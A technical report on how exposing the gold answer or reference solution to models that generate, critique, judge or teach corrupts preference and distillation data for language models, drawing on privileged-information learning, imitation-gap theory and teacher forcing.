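# Showing the gold answer to generators and critics: how it corrupts preference data

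## Where the gold answer enters preference and critique data

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and critique data record what is wrong with a response. Developers use both to train large language models after pretraining on general text. Other language models now produce much of this data, partly because they cost less than human annotators. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts one human preference judgment at about a dollar or more and a model's at less than a cent.

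People who build preference and critique data for mathematics, science and programming often have the gold answer, which is the final answer to a training problem that they take as correct. Sometimes they also have a reference solution, which sets out the steps. Both are called privileged information, because they are available while the data are being made but not when the trained model is used on new problems. Builders routinely add this information to the input of the models that make their data, and the effect depends a great deal on where they add it.

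### Preference pairs and what models learn from them

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. People or models can supply both the responses and the ranking, and some datasets take the ranking from votes on web forums (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*).

The older way to use such pairs goes through a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. Fitting it requires some link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

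$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers y_c to y_r. Equal scores give one half, and a score 2 higher for y_c gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change this probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), averaged over the dataset. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

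Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best solution to that penalised reinforcement-learning problem fixes the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The term cancels when one subtracts one response's reward from the other's, which leaves a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

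$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad s(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to response y after prompt x. π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this stage. β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to that reference, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The quantity s acts as a reward, and it grows as the model makes a response more likely relative to the reference model. A training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on pairs where the rejected response currently has the higher reward.

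Neither loss has a term for correctness. Both depend only on the difference between two texts, so any feature that regularly separates chosen from rejected responses can lower the loss, whether it is a valid step, length, or a turn of phrase. *DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes response pairs useful, compared the distribution of differences in several preference datasets with the distribution of changes in models trained on them. The two were similar for both relevant and irrelevant features. The more prominent a difference was in the data, the more of it the model learned.

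### One problem, four places for the answer

A data pipeline uses three kinds of model. A generator writes candidate responses, a critic points out errors in them, and a judge gives only a score or a choice. The student is the model trained on the resulting data.

In one problem from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find how many she sold in all. The reference solution calculates 24 clips for May and adds 48 + 24 to get the gold answer, 72. The builder can use this answer to grade finished responses, or can include it in the generator's prompt, in the prompt of a critic or judge, or in the input of a teacher that scores the student's writing token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

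The most familiar use of the gold answer is grading. The generator sees only the problem, so its responses are answer-blind, and a program or a judge then compares each final answer with 72. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 solutions per GSM8K problem from Llama-2-70B-chat, sorted them into right and wrong, and drew ten pairs per problem with a right solution as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. Four rounds of this took the model from 55.6% to 81.6% on the test problems. On the first round's pairs, plain DPO reached only 61.8%, compared with 73.1% when they added a term that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen text. Builders who want single solutions instead of pairs keep the right ones and discard the rest, which is called rejection sampling. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes it at scale, with up to 32 solutions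 per problem and a judge model that checks whether the final answers agree.

To produce solutions that mix text with Python code, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMathInstruct-1*, put the dataset's own text solution, which included the answer, in the generator's prompt. The generator reached the right answer on considerably more problems, but when they read the output, they found that many solutions were shortcuts. For the clips problem, the equivalent would be a program whose only line prints 72. These shortcuts were hard to filter out because the generator had found so many ways to copy the result. They settled on masking, which replaces the computed numbers in the reference solution with letters, so that the generator would read "48 / 2 = M" and still have to find M.

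A critic receives a problem and an attempted solution. Suppose the attempt misreads "half as many" as "twice as many", gets 96 for that step instead of 24, and ends with 144. If the prompt includes the reference solution, the critic can compare the two values for that step. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, built critique data this way, then removed the reference from the training input so that the student learned to produce the critique from the problem and the attempt alone. They also had to deal with critiques that approved every step and then suddenly rejected the final answer, as one would expect from a critic that had the correct answer but had not found the error.

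Judges can receive references too, even where no single answer is correct. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave eleven judge models a strong model's response to the same instruction and asked which of two other responses was better. Agreement with human annotators rose from 73.7% to 79.1% on average. In a later experiment, the models being trained used references to label the preference pairs for their own DPO training.

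The last place is harder to picture, because the model holding the answer writes nothing at all. In the method of Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, one language model plays two parts. As student it gets the clips problem and writes an attempt. As teacher it gets the problem together with the reference solution, then runs over the student's attempt and computes how probable each next token would be. In one version of the method, the training signal at position n is

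$$A_n = \log p(\hat y_n \mid x, y^\star, \hat y_{<n}) - \log p(\hat y_n \mid x, \hat y_{<n})$$

where ŷ_n is the token the student wrote, ŷ_<n is everything it had written before that, and y* is the reference solution. If the student writes "48 × 2" for May, the "2" should be less likely with the reference in view than without it. A_n is then negative, and training makes the token rarer. The main version compares the two full distributions over possible next tokens, not just the token that appeared. This is a form of self-distillation: a model learns to match its own predictions under a richer context.

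### Selecting text and writing text

When the gold answer is used only for grading, the generator writes its solutions without seeing the answer, and grading determines which ones to keep. This filtering can make one kind of solution more common in the dataset, but it cannot add a solution that the generator would never have produced without help. If the answer is in the generator's prompt, it can influence every word of the solution. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting mismatch. The generator samples reasoning R from P(R | Q, A), given question Q and answer A, while the student will have to produce it from P(R | Q).

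Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran close to an ideal test of how much this matters in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had one model, Qwen3-8B, write solutions to the same 935 maths problems under two prompts. One prompt gave only the problem, while the other added the gold answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it, which is a request for rationalization. They kept only solutions with the right final answer and trained a copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the original model had scored 95.2%. Training on the answer-blind solutions left the score almost unchanged at 95.1%, but training on the answer-conditioned ones lowered it by about 16 points to 78.9%, even though every solution in both sets had the right final answer.

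One detail of that experiment cuts against a simple ban on showing answers. Lee and colleagues also left the answer visible but changed the instruction, and with neutral wording the loss shrank to about a point. So most of the damage came from asking the model to write towards the answer. (The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on single solutions, and its size need not carry over to preference pairs.)

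The pipeline stage alone doesn't determine whether the gold answer is used to select training text or to write it. A judge with the reference in its prompt only selects, provided nobody trains on its explanations, whereas a critic with the same reference writes, because its critique is itself the training text. The token-by-token teacher falls between the two, because the student wrote the attempt but the reference solution affects every token's score. Some methods do both. Pang and colleagues mostly used selection, but they also added the human-written reference solution to the pool of chosen responses, since the model might never produce a correct one for some problems.

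Selection also has faults. A solution can reach the gold answer of 72 by bad reasoning and still pass the filter. Toshniwal and colleagues thought such cases were rare in their data but did not try to remove them. A judge that sees a reference may also favour solutions that resemble it. In their best prompt, Shi and colleagues told the judge to mark down content that went beyond the reference, which is sensible for a factual question but less so for a maths problem with several good solutions.

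### What counts as corrupt

The gold answer can corrupt preference data even when every label is correct. Training on the data then rewards features that are present because the model that wrote or scored the text had the answer, such as stating the result before deriving it or rejecting a total without finding the faulty step. A false label, for example one that marks 144 as the better answer, is a separate problem.

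For preference pairs there is a way to put a number on this. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, divide the features of a response into those a developer wants the model to prefer, such as correctness, and spurious ones to which it should stay indifferent. For a feature f that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define

$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_c) > f(y_r)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_c) = f(y_r)\big)$$

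This is how often one could identify the chosen response from f alone, breaking ties with a coin toss. A spurious feature should score one half. If one generator always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, independently of each other, the score is ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|, where p_c and p_r are the rates at which the two generators show the feature. More data of the same kind does not bring this score closer to one half.

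Curci and colleagues had in mind a large model paired with a small one, but pairing a generator that sees the gold answer with one that doesn't has the same structure. In Lee and colleagues' data, 47.4% of the answer-conditioned solutions stated the gold answer within the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the answer-blind ones. Marking the answer-conditioned solutions as chosen and the answer-blind ones as rejected would give this feature an Acc_f of about 0.60. That is a modest edge, but this is one crude feature, and a model in training can combine many. The same arithmetic suggests that DPO gives a model little signal to learn a feature that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, even if both came from a generator that had the answer.

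This matters only if it harms the student, so the other half of the definition is competence, meaning accuracy on new problems with only the problem in the input. For a critic, the input also includes the attempt under review. This definition leaves aside whether a model "really" reasons. Damage can then be measured as the accuracy of a student trained on answer-blind data minus that of a student trained on answer-conditioned data, with everything else held fixed. Lee and colleagues' figure by that measure is 16.2 points, averaged over three training runs.

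### Why builders show the answer anyway

Answer-blind sampling finds no correct solution to some hard problems. Toshniwal and colleagues used Mixtral, one of the better open models of early 2024, and 128 attempts per problem produced at least one correct solution for 99.1% of GSM8K problems. On the harder MATH dataset, 224 attempts per problem reached only 80.1%, and the gain from further sampling was roughly logarithmic. Adding masked reference solutions and prompts written for each branch of mathematics raised coverage to 87.5% with the same number of attempts. Without any such help, the dataset loses the problems from which the student has most to learn, and ends up with many solutions to easy problems and few to hard ones. A stronger generator solves more of these problems, but developers also want to train on harder ones.

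Reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong grades has a related difficulty, because common methods compare each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from them. When Zhao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with one such method, more than half of its batches had stopped carrying any signal within 100 steps. Their informed teacher still gives feedback on every token of a failed attempt.

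Peng and colleagues point out that checked question–answer pairs are abundant while step-by-step derivations are scarce. The obvious shortcut is to ask a model to fill in the steps. Tang and colleagues gave their critic reference solutions because a critic without one tended to approve wrong work.

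## Deciding whether an uninformed student can learn from an informed teacher

Long before language models, machine-learning researchers had training data that included information the model would lack in use. A hospital that wants to predict an operation's outcome beforehand has records of what happened during and after earlier operations. A robot in a simulator can learn from a controller that reads the simulator's exact state, although the real robot will have only a camera. Researchers studying classification mostly report gains from such extra information, but researchers studying imitation have explained how it can leave the student worse off.

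### Privileged information as a measure of difficulty

*A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) introduced learning using privileged information. Ordinary training data are pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. This framework adds x*, which is available only during training, to form triplets (x, x*, y). In an example from *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015), x is a biopsy image, y is whether the tissue is cancerous, and x* is a pathologist's description of the image. The classifier has to work from the image alone because a surgeon in the middle of an operation can't wait for the pathologist.

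Their first algorithm, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and tries to leave a wide margin on both sides of it. With labels y_i of +1 or −1, weights w and an offset b, an SVM with n training examples solves

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

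The slack ξ_i is the amount by which example i falls short of the margin. It is zero for an example that meets the margin and above 1 for one on the wrong side of the boundary, so it roughly measures how hard the example is. C sets the penalty on slack. Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that the slacks make learning slow. The SVM must estimate one slack per example as well as the weights, so it always has more unknowns than examples. If an oracle supplied the slacks of the best possible classifier, the SVM would only have to find the weights.

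No real teacher knows those numbers, but a pathologist's description may well show which images are ambiguous. SVM+ therefore computes each slack from the privileged features, using a second linear function with its own weights w* and offset d. Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, write the problem as

$$\min_{w,b,w^*,d}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w^*\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^n (w^*\!\cdot x_i^* + d)$$

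$$\text{subject to} \quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1-(w^*\!\cdot x_i^* + d), \quad w^*\!\cdot x_i^* + d \ge 0$$

The constant γ limits how complicated the slack function can be. Gavrilov (2012) points out in the slides *SVM+* that the solution becomes the ordinary SVM solution as γ goes to zero, which amounts to rejecting the privileged information.

After training, SVM+ discards w* and d and classifies new inputs with w and b. The pathologist's words affected only how much allowance each image received. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) cites a result that an ordinary SVM with a suitable weight on each example can reproduce any SVM+ solution. SVM+ is therefore much closer to grading with the gold answer than to writing with the answer in view, because the privileged information determines which examples count and the student never has to imitate it.

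### What the speed-up requires

Statistical learning theory bounds how far a trained classifier's error can exceed that of the best classifier of the same type. With n training examples, the bound shrinks like 1/n if some classifier of that type fits the data perfectly, and like 1/√n otherwise. If an oracle supplies the slack for each training example, the bound shrinks at the faster rate even without a perfect fit. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference by comparing 100,000 examples with 320, which is roughly the square root. Their comparison leaves out the bounds' constants, so it isn't a forecast for a particular dataset.

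A real teacher gives the faster rate only under certain conditions. Pechyony and Vapnik require that some function of x* reproduce the best classifier's loss on every example, and that learning be fast once the privileged features are included. They construct a case with four points on a line, where the best rule is wrong with probability 1/4 − 2ε and a very different rule is wrong with probability 1/4 + ε. When ε is small, telling these rules apart takes many ordinary examples, but a well-chosen x* lets the learner do it at the 1/n rate. If no function of x* matches the best classifier's losses, training still converges quickly, but possibly to a worse classifier. Vapnik and Izmailov add that the learner must also learn the slack function, and that in standard situations this too happens at the slow rate.

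Pechyony and Vapnik claimed in 2010 that the capacity of the combined problem equals the sum of the capacities of its two parts. Capacity here means VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. Sharoni and Sabato disproved the claim by building two sets of rules, each of capacity d, whose combination has capacity 3d. Their corrected bound still grows in proportion to the sum, so it differs from the original only by a constant factor. More importantly for this report, they also found that the worst-case guarantee beats ordinary learning only if the privileged information has about the same capacity as the ordinary input or less. A teacher's verdict on a five-point scale could meet this condition, but a reference solution in free text probably wouldn't.

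Gains in practice were uneven and sometimes large. Vapnik's slides *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher* report results on classifying proteins from their amino-acid sequences, with their three-dimensional structure as privileged information. SVM+ brought no improvement in 11 of 77 comparisons and cut the error by a factor of at least 2.5 in 22. For one pair of protein families, the error fell from 43.3% to 6.7%. A classifier that had the structure at test time made no errors on that pair.

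### Copying the teacher's predictions

In Vapnik and Izmailov's second mechanism, knowledge transfer, the student learns to predict useful privileged features from its ordinary input and then classifies with those predictions. They tested this on aerial video, using 15 features from a wide-view camera as the ordinary input and 116 from a high-resolution camera as the privileged information. With 192 training examples, knowledge transfer closed almost 70% of the gap in error between the two cameras.

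Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, proposed a simpler recipe, generalized distillation. First, train a teacher f_t to predict y from x*. Second, record its probabilities for every class on every training example, which are called soft labels. Third, train a student f_s that receives only x, using both the soft labels and the true ones:

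$$f_s = \arg\min_{f}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(y_i,\sigma(f(x_i))\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(s_i,\sigma(f(x_i))\big)\Big], \qquad s_i = \sigma\big(f_t(x_i^*)/T\big)$$

Here σ turns scores into class probabilities, and ℓ(p, q) = −Σ_k p_k log q_k is the cross-entropy, which penalises the student for giving low probability to classes that have high probability under the target. The temperature T controls how even the soft labels are. The imitation parameter λ runs from 0, where the student trains only on the true labels, to 1, where it trains only on the teacher's soft labels. In their analysis, a teacher helps if it comes from a small class of functions, approximates the truth well, and gives soft labels from which the student learns faster than from plain labels.

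Four of their simulations illustrate this. Each has 50 ordinary features, 200 training examples and a linear classifier as the student, and the results are averages over 100 repetitions.

| What the teacher had | Teacher's accuracy | Student without teacher | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example's exact distance from the true boundary, where the labels were noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
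| The inputs before someone added noise to them | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter, the same three throughout | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three features that matter, a different random three in each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

All four teachers were excellent. Lopez-Paz and colleagues attribute the failure with noisy inputs to the clean inputs carrying no information about the noise, so the student can't remove it. The last two rows give a sharper comparison. The student can learn a general fact like "only features 4, 17 and 31 matter" and apply it to any new input. If the three features change at random from one example to the next, knowing them helps the teacher just as much, but the student's input doesn't show which three apply.

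Distillation did not hurt in either failure because of how soft labels average. If the teacher's soft labels are accurate probabilities given all its information, averaging them over the information the student lacks gives accurate probabilities given the information the student has. This average is the right target for a student that only has to predict a label, but not for one that has to act.

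### The imitator learns an average

Imitation learning trains a student to choose the actions that an expert would choose. The expert often has information that the student lacks (privileged information), because this makes the expert easy to build. For instance, a navigation expert can compute the shortest path from a full map. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's the imitation gap, and proves what the student learns.

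Let o be what the student observes, z what only the teacher observes, and a an action. The teacher chooses actions with probabilities π_T(a | o, z), the student with probabilities π(a | o), and training minimises the cross-entropy between them:

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{o,z}\Big[\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid o,z)\,\log \pi(a\mid o)\Big]$$

Now hold o fixed. The term log π(a | o) doesn't depend on z, so the average over z applies only to the teacher's probabilities. Writing that average as π̄, the loss at o becomes

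$$-\sum_a \bar\pi(a\mid o)\log\pi(a\mid o) = H(\bar\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\Vert\,\pi), \qquad \bar\pi(a\mid o) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_T(a\mid o,z)\,\big|\,o\big]$$

The entropy H(π̄) doesn't depend on the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, which measures how far apart two distributions are, is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The best student therefore has π = π̄, which means it takes each action as often as the teacher does on average across all the situations that look the same to the student.

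The result applies directly to a language model that imitates text. The observation o is the problem and the text so far, the action a is the next token, and z is the gold answer or reference solution.

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor, can see only a short distance, and must reach a goal at one end. A sensible agent picks a direction, walks until it can see the end, and turns round if the goal isn't there. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, going left in half the cases and right in the other half. An imitator therefore steps left or right at random until it can see an end.

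### Two doors

A smaller example quantifies the loss. A prize is behind one of two doors, with equal chances. The teacher sees which door it is, opens it and scores 1. A player who can't see the prize can check first, say by walking round to a window, and then open the right door. The walk deducts 0.1, so this scores 0.9. Opening the wrong door scores 0.

| Action | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Average |
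|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Open the right door | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Check, then open | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The teacher always opens the door with the prize, which is the left door half the time and the right door half the time, so it never checks. By the averaging result, the imitator opens each door with probability one half and scores 0.5. Checking has the highest average score, but no demonstration includes it.

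More demonstrations only make the student more confident in giving each door a probability of one half. Asking the teacher what to do from the student's own position doesn't help either, because the teacher again names a door instead of checking. A teacher that couldn't see the prize would check and score 0.9. That is lower than the informed teacher's score, but the student could copy this teacher exactly and also score 0.9, which is better than it does by copying the informed one.

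Knowing where the prize is does no harm if the builder uses that knowledge only to score the student's attempts. Suppose a student checks in 10% of its attempts and guesses in the rest, and the builder retrains it by rejection sampling. Every attempt with a check succeeds but only half of the guesses do, so the odds of checking double with each round. The share of attempts with a check rises from 10% to 18% after one round and to 64% after four. If the student never checks at the start, the share stays at zero, because selection can only reinforce behavior that already occurs.

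Weihs and colleagues describe a harsher version, Poisoned Doors. One of four doors gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the agent must discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. The imitator doesn't know, so it opens one of the three uncoded doors at random and averages −2/3, when it could have learned the code and received 1. Reinforcement learning after the imitation may not repair this, because the agent would have to unlearn its habit and then find the full code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. Imitation before reinforcement learning is then strictly worse than reinforcement learning alone.

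A model solving a problem gathers information by checking its work, such as by substituting a result back into the equation, deriving it a second way, or abandoning an approach that leads nowhere. This uses tokens, and a teacher that already has the answer gains nothing from it. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the same point about agents in general, whose experts never demonstrate the exploration that the student needs. A student trained on such text learns to skip these checks, and reasoning models do lose some of their self-correction when they learn from informed teachers. The final answers in the data won't reveal the problem, because the teacher's answers are always correct.

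The analogy is imperfect because the position of the prize is absent from the student's input, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem follows from its statement. A student with unlimited computing power could derive the answer immediately, so the teacher would have no advantage. A real model can do only a limited amount of computation before writing each token, so the answer to a hard problem is effectively hidden at the start and becomes available only as the model works.

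### When the gap can be closed

In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) identify a condition on the environment that makes it safe to imitate an informed expert. This "deterministic filter condition" means roughly that the student's own record of past observations and actions determines the hidden state. When it holds, the data and computation needed for training grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also show that without it, imitation can miss near-optimal behaviour even in environments where the observations are informative and other efficient methods exist.

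For those environments, they analyse a method that gives the privileged information to a value function, which estimates how well things are going, while the student acts on its own observations. This resembles scoring the doors rather than demonstrating a choice. The method needs some care, because earlier work had shown that a value function biases the student's training if it depends only on the hidden state and not on what the student has observed.

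One can also limit where the student imitates. Weihs and colleagues' own method, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary model that has only the student's observations and tries to reproduce the teacher's action. The loss at each state is

$$w\cdot(\text{imitation loss}) + (1-w)\cdot(\text{reinforcement-learning loss})$$

where w is close to 1 if the auxiliary model succeeds and falls towards 0 if it fails. In the corridor, the student would imitate once it can see an end and learn from reward until then. Across thirteen tasks ADVISOR outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and the usual ways of combining them.

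Other researchers change the teacher. In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, Weihs and colleagues found that students did best with teachers whose field of view was closest to their own. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), a study of language-model agents, gives a guarantee for the student that depends on how well the expert performs and how closely the student can reproduce its actions. More privileged information improves the expert's performance but makes its actions harder for the student to reproduce. The paper therefore uses an expert that comes as close as possible to the informed one while staying within a fixed KL distance of an uninformed one. In the two-door game, a tight enough limit would produce a teacher that mostly checks. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) instead smooths the expert before the student imitates it, much as older methods add noise to demonstrations.

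### The recoverability test

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) draws a rule of thumb from the robotics literature: privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives in use, and harmful if the student must presuppose or memorise it. The paper cites a self-driving system in which a camera-only student learned successfully from a teacher that knew the exact layout of the scene, because the layout was visible in the image. A model that reasons in text may also work the information out, but it must do so before the text relies on it. The test for a training example is therefore whether the student, given only the problem and the text so far, could have known what the writer knew at that point.

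Suppose a problem asks for the largest root of x³ − 2x² − 23x + 60 = 0, and the gold answer is 4. A generator that has this answer may write "Try x = 4", substitute it, get 64 − 32 − 92 + 60 = 0, divide out the factor, and confirm that the other roots are smaller. Every line is correct, but the student has no way of knowing to try 4. Over many such problems, it learns to try a plausible number and proceed as if it will work, and it sees no examples of what to do when the number fails.

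A general method passes the test. Any whole-number root must divide 60, so the student can try the divisors in order. Substituting 1 gives 36, substituting 2 gives 14, and substituting 3 gives zero. Dividing by x − 3 leaves x² + x − 20, which factors into (x − 4)(x + 5), so the largest root is 4. The student can read the 60 off the problem, carry out every step itself, and do the same with the next equation. The two failed trials are useful because they show the student how to continue after a failure. The teacher may well have known the answer while writing this solution, but that would do no harm because no step depends on it.

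Robert and Qader report some direct evidence for language models, from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues varied what a strong teacher saw while a weaker student learned from it. On C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, and 71.3 when the teacher had step-by-step hints that left the steps for the solver to carry out. The test predicts this order, though the result comes from one benchmark and one training set-up.

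Robert and Qader also rank types of privileged information by risk, with the final answer as the most dangerous, followed by the full worked solution, then plans, grading criteria and feedback on errors. They warn that the evidence only partly supports this ranking. A fixed ranking also doesn't account for what the student can work out alone. Almost any current model can get the answer 72 to the clips problem with a line of arithmetic, while the plan of a hard proof can depend on an idea that a small model would never find. An answer in the prompt also doesn't have to affect the generated text, which may be why it did so little damage in Lee and colleagues' experiment when the instruction was neutral.

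Builders could adapt the auxiliary model in ADVISOR to measure recoverability instead of judging it by eye. They would give a copy of the student only the problem and the text so far, then measure the probability it assigns to the teacher's next step. A low probability is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove harm, because there are often several equally good ways to continue and the copy may have favored another. In the cubic, for example, "try x = 1" and "try x = −1" are both sensible ways to begin. Builders should worry if the teacher repeatedly takes steps that the student rates as improbable and that turn out to be exactly right.

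## Training on correct text that the model could not have written

The recoverability test treats the text so far as given. In ordinary training, that text comes from a finished, correct solution, but in use the student has to write it itself. This difference exists whether or not the generator had the gold answer.

Williams and Zipser described the training method, called teacher forcing, for recurrent neural networks in 1989, and developers still use it to train language models on fixed text. At each position the model receives the problem and the correct solution up to that point, and training makes the correct next token more likely. For a problem x and a solution y of L tokens, training maximises

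$$\sum_{n=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

where y_<n is the correct text before token n. When the student learns to write 72 in the clips problem, its input already includes "48 / 2 = 24" and "48 + 24 =". DPO computes the probability of each response from the same kind of sum, so it also scores every token after a prefix that the student may never have written.

Researchers have made two separate complaints about teacher forcing. One is that the student doesn't learn to continue from its own mistakes. The other is that a correct prefix can give away the hard part of the problem, so the student never learns to solve that part.

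### Continuing from a mistake

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, noted that an early mistake can put a model in a situation its training never covered, where it is likely to make more mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is known as exposure bias. Even without the mismatch, a 1% error rate per token gives about an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens.

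Their remedy, scheduled sampling, gives the model the true previous token with probability ε at each step of training, and otherwise gives it its own prediction. The value of ε starts near 1 and falls during training. On image captioning, this raised CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1, and their entry came first in a 2015 captioning competition. Always feeding the model its own predictions lowered the score to 49.7.

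Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, objected that scheduled sampling changes the prefix but leaves the target as it was. Suppose the training data consist of "black cat" and "white dog", equally often. If the true phrase is "white dog" and the model writes "black", training then teaches it to write "dog" after "black". For two-word sequences in which the model already gets the first word's frequencies right, the best prediction under this objective is

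$$\varepsilon\,P(x_2\mid x_1) + (1-\varepsilon)\,P(x_2)$$

With ε at one half, "cat" follows "black" only 75% of the time, and with ε at zero the model's second word does not depend on the first. Huszár suspected that the method had done well in the competition partly because training stopped before reaching this optimum. A student that trains on its own text needs targets that fit that text, and an informed teacher can supply them by scoring the student's attempts.

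How badly errors build up depends on whether the student can match the text it learns from. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the text's distribution exactly, then with enough data the error does not grow with the length of the text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where no setting does. It measures error as the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and that of the training text, which is zero when the two are equal. In its examples, the best available model has error ε² (a different ε from the coin's), while next-token training can produce a model whose error is of order ε² times the length. The paper also proves that no objective that sums losses over individual tokens can avoid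 this factor of length in general.

Rohatgi and colleagues write that such a mismatch may arise, for example, from privileged information or from training a weak model on a strong model's output. It can also arise from training a student on an answer-conditioned solution to a hard problem, if the student can't work out the answer before it starts writing.

Some recent models still show exposure bias. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The more wrong totals they edited into the earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including models with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and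 colleagues suggest two possible reasons, that reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely continuations and that these models reason about each turn from scratch.

### When the prefix gives the hard step away

The usual argument about compounding errors assumes that training has produced a good next-token predictor. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task where training fails to produce one. The model receives a star graph, in which several paths of equal length lead away from a central node, and has to write the path from the centre to a given goal node.

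Suppose the centre is node 7 and the paths are 7→12→5→31, 7→40→22→9 and 7→3→18→26. The prompt lists the nine edges in random order, then gives 7 as the start and 9 as the goal. The correct output is 7, 40, 22, 9. Each training example has new random labels and a new order of edges, so the model needs a general method. One is to work backwards from the goal. Only 22 leads to 9, only 40 leads to 22, and 40 is next to the start.

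Under teacher forcing, the model doesn't need this method for most of the path. When the target is 22, the input contains 40, so the model can find 22 by looking for the edge that begins with 40. It can find 9 from 22 in the same way, without looking at the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

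The lookup fails only for the first node after the start, because three edges begin with 7. To choose between them, the model must trace the whole path back from the goal before it writes anything. The loss on this token gives little help in learning that trace, because it improves on guessing only when every step is right. If there are ten candidate operations for each of three steps, only one combination in 1,000 works, and the other 999 do no better than guessing. The later nodes provide no further signal, because the lookup already predicts them. Without the lookup, the model could have learned the trace from them in stages, since finding 22 from the goal takes only one backward step.

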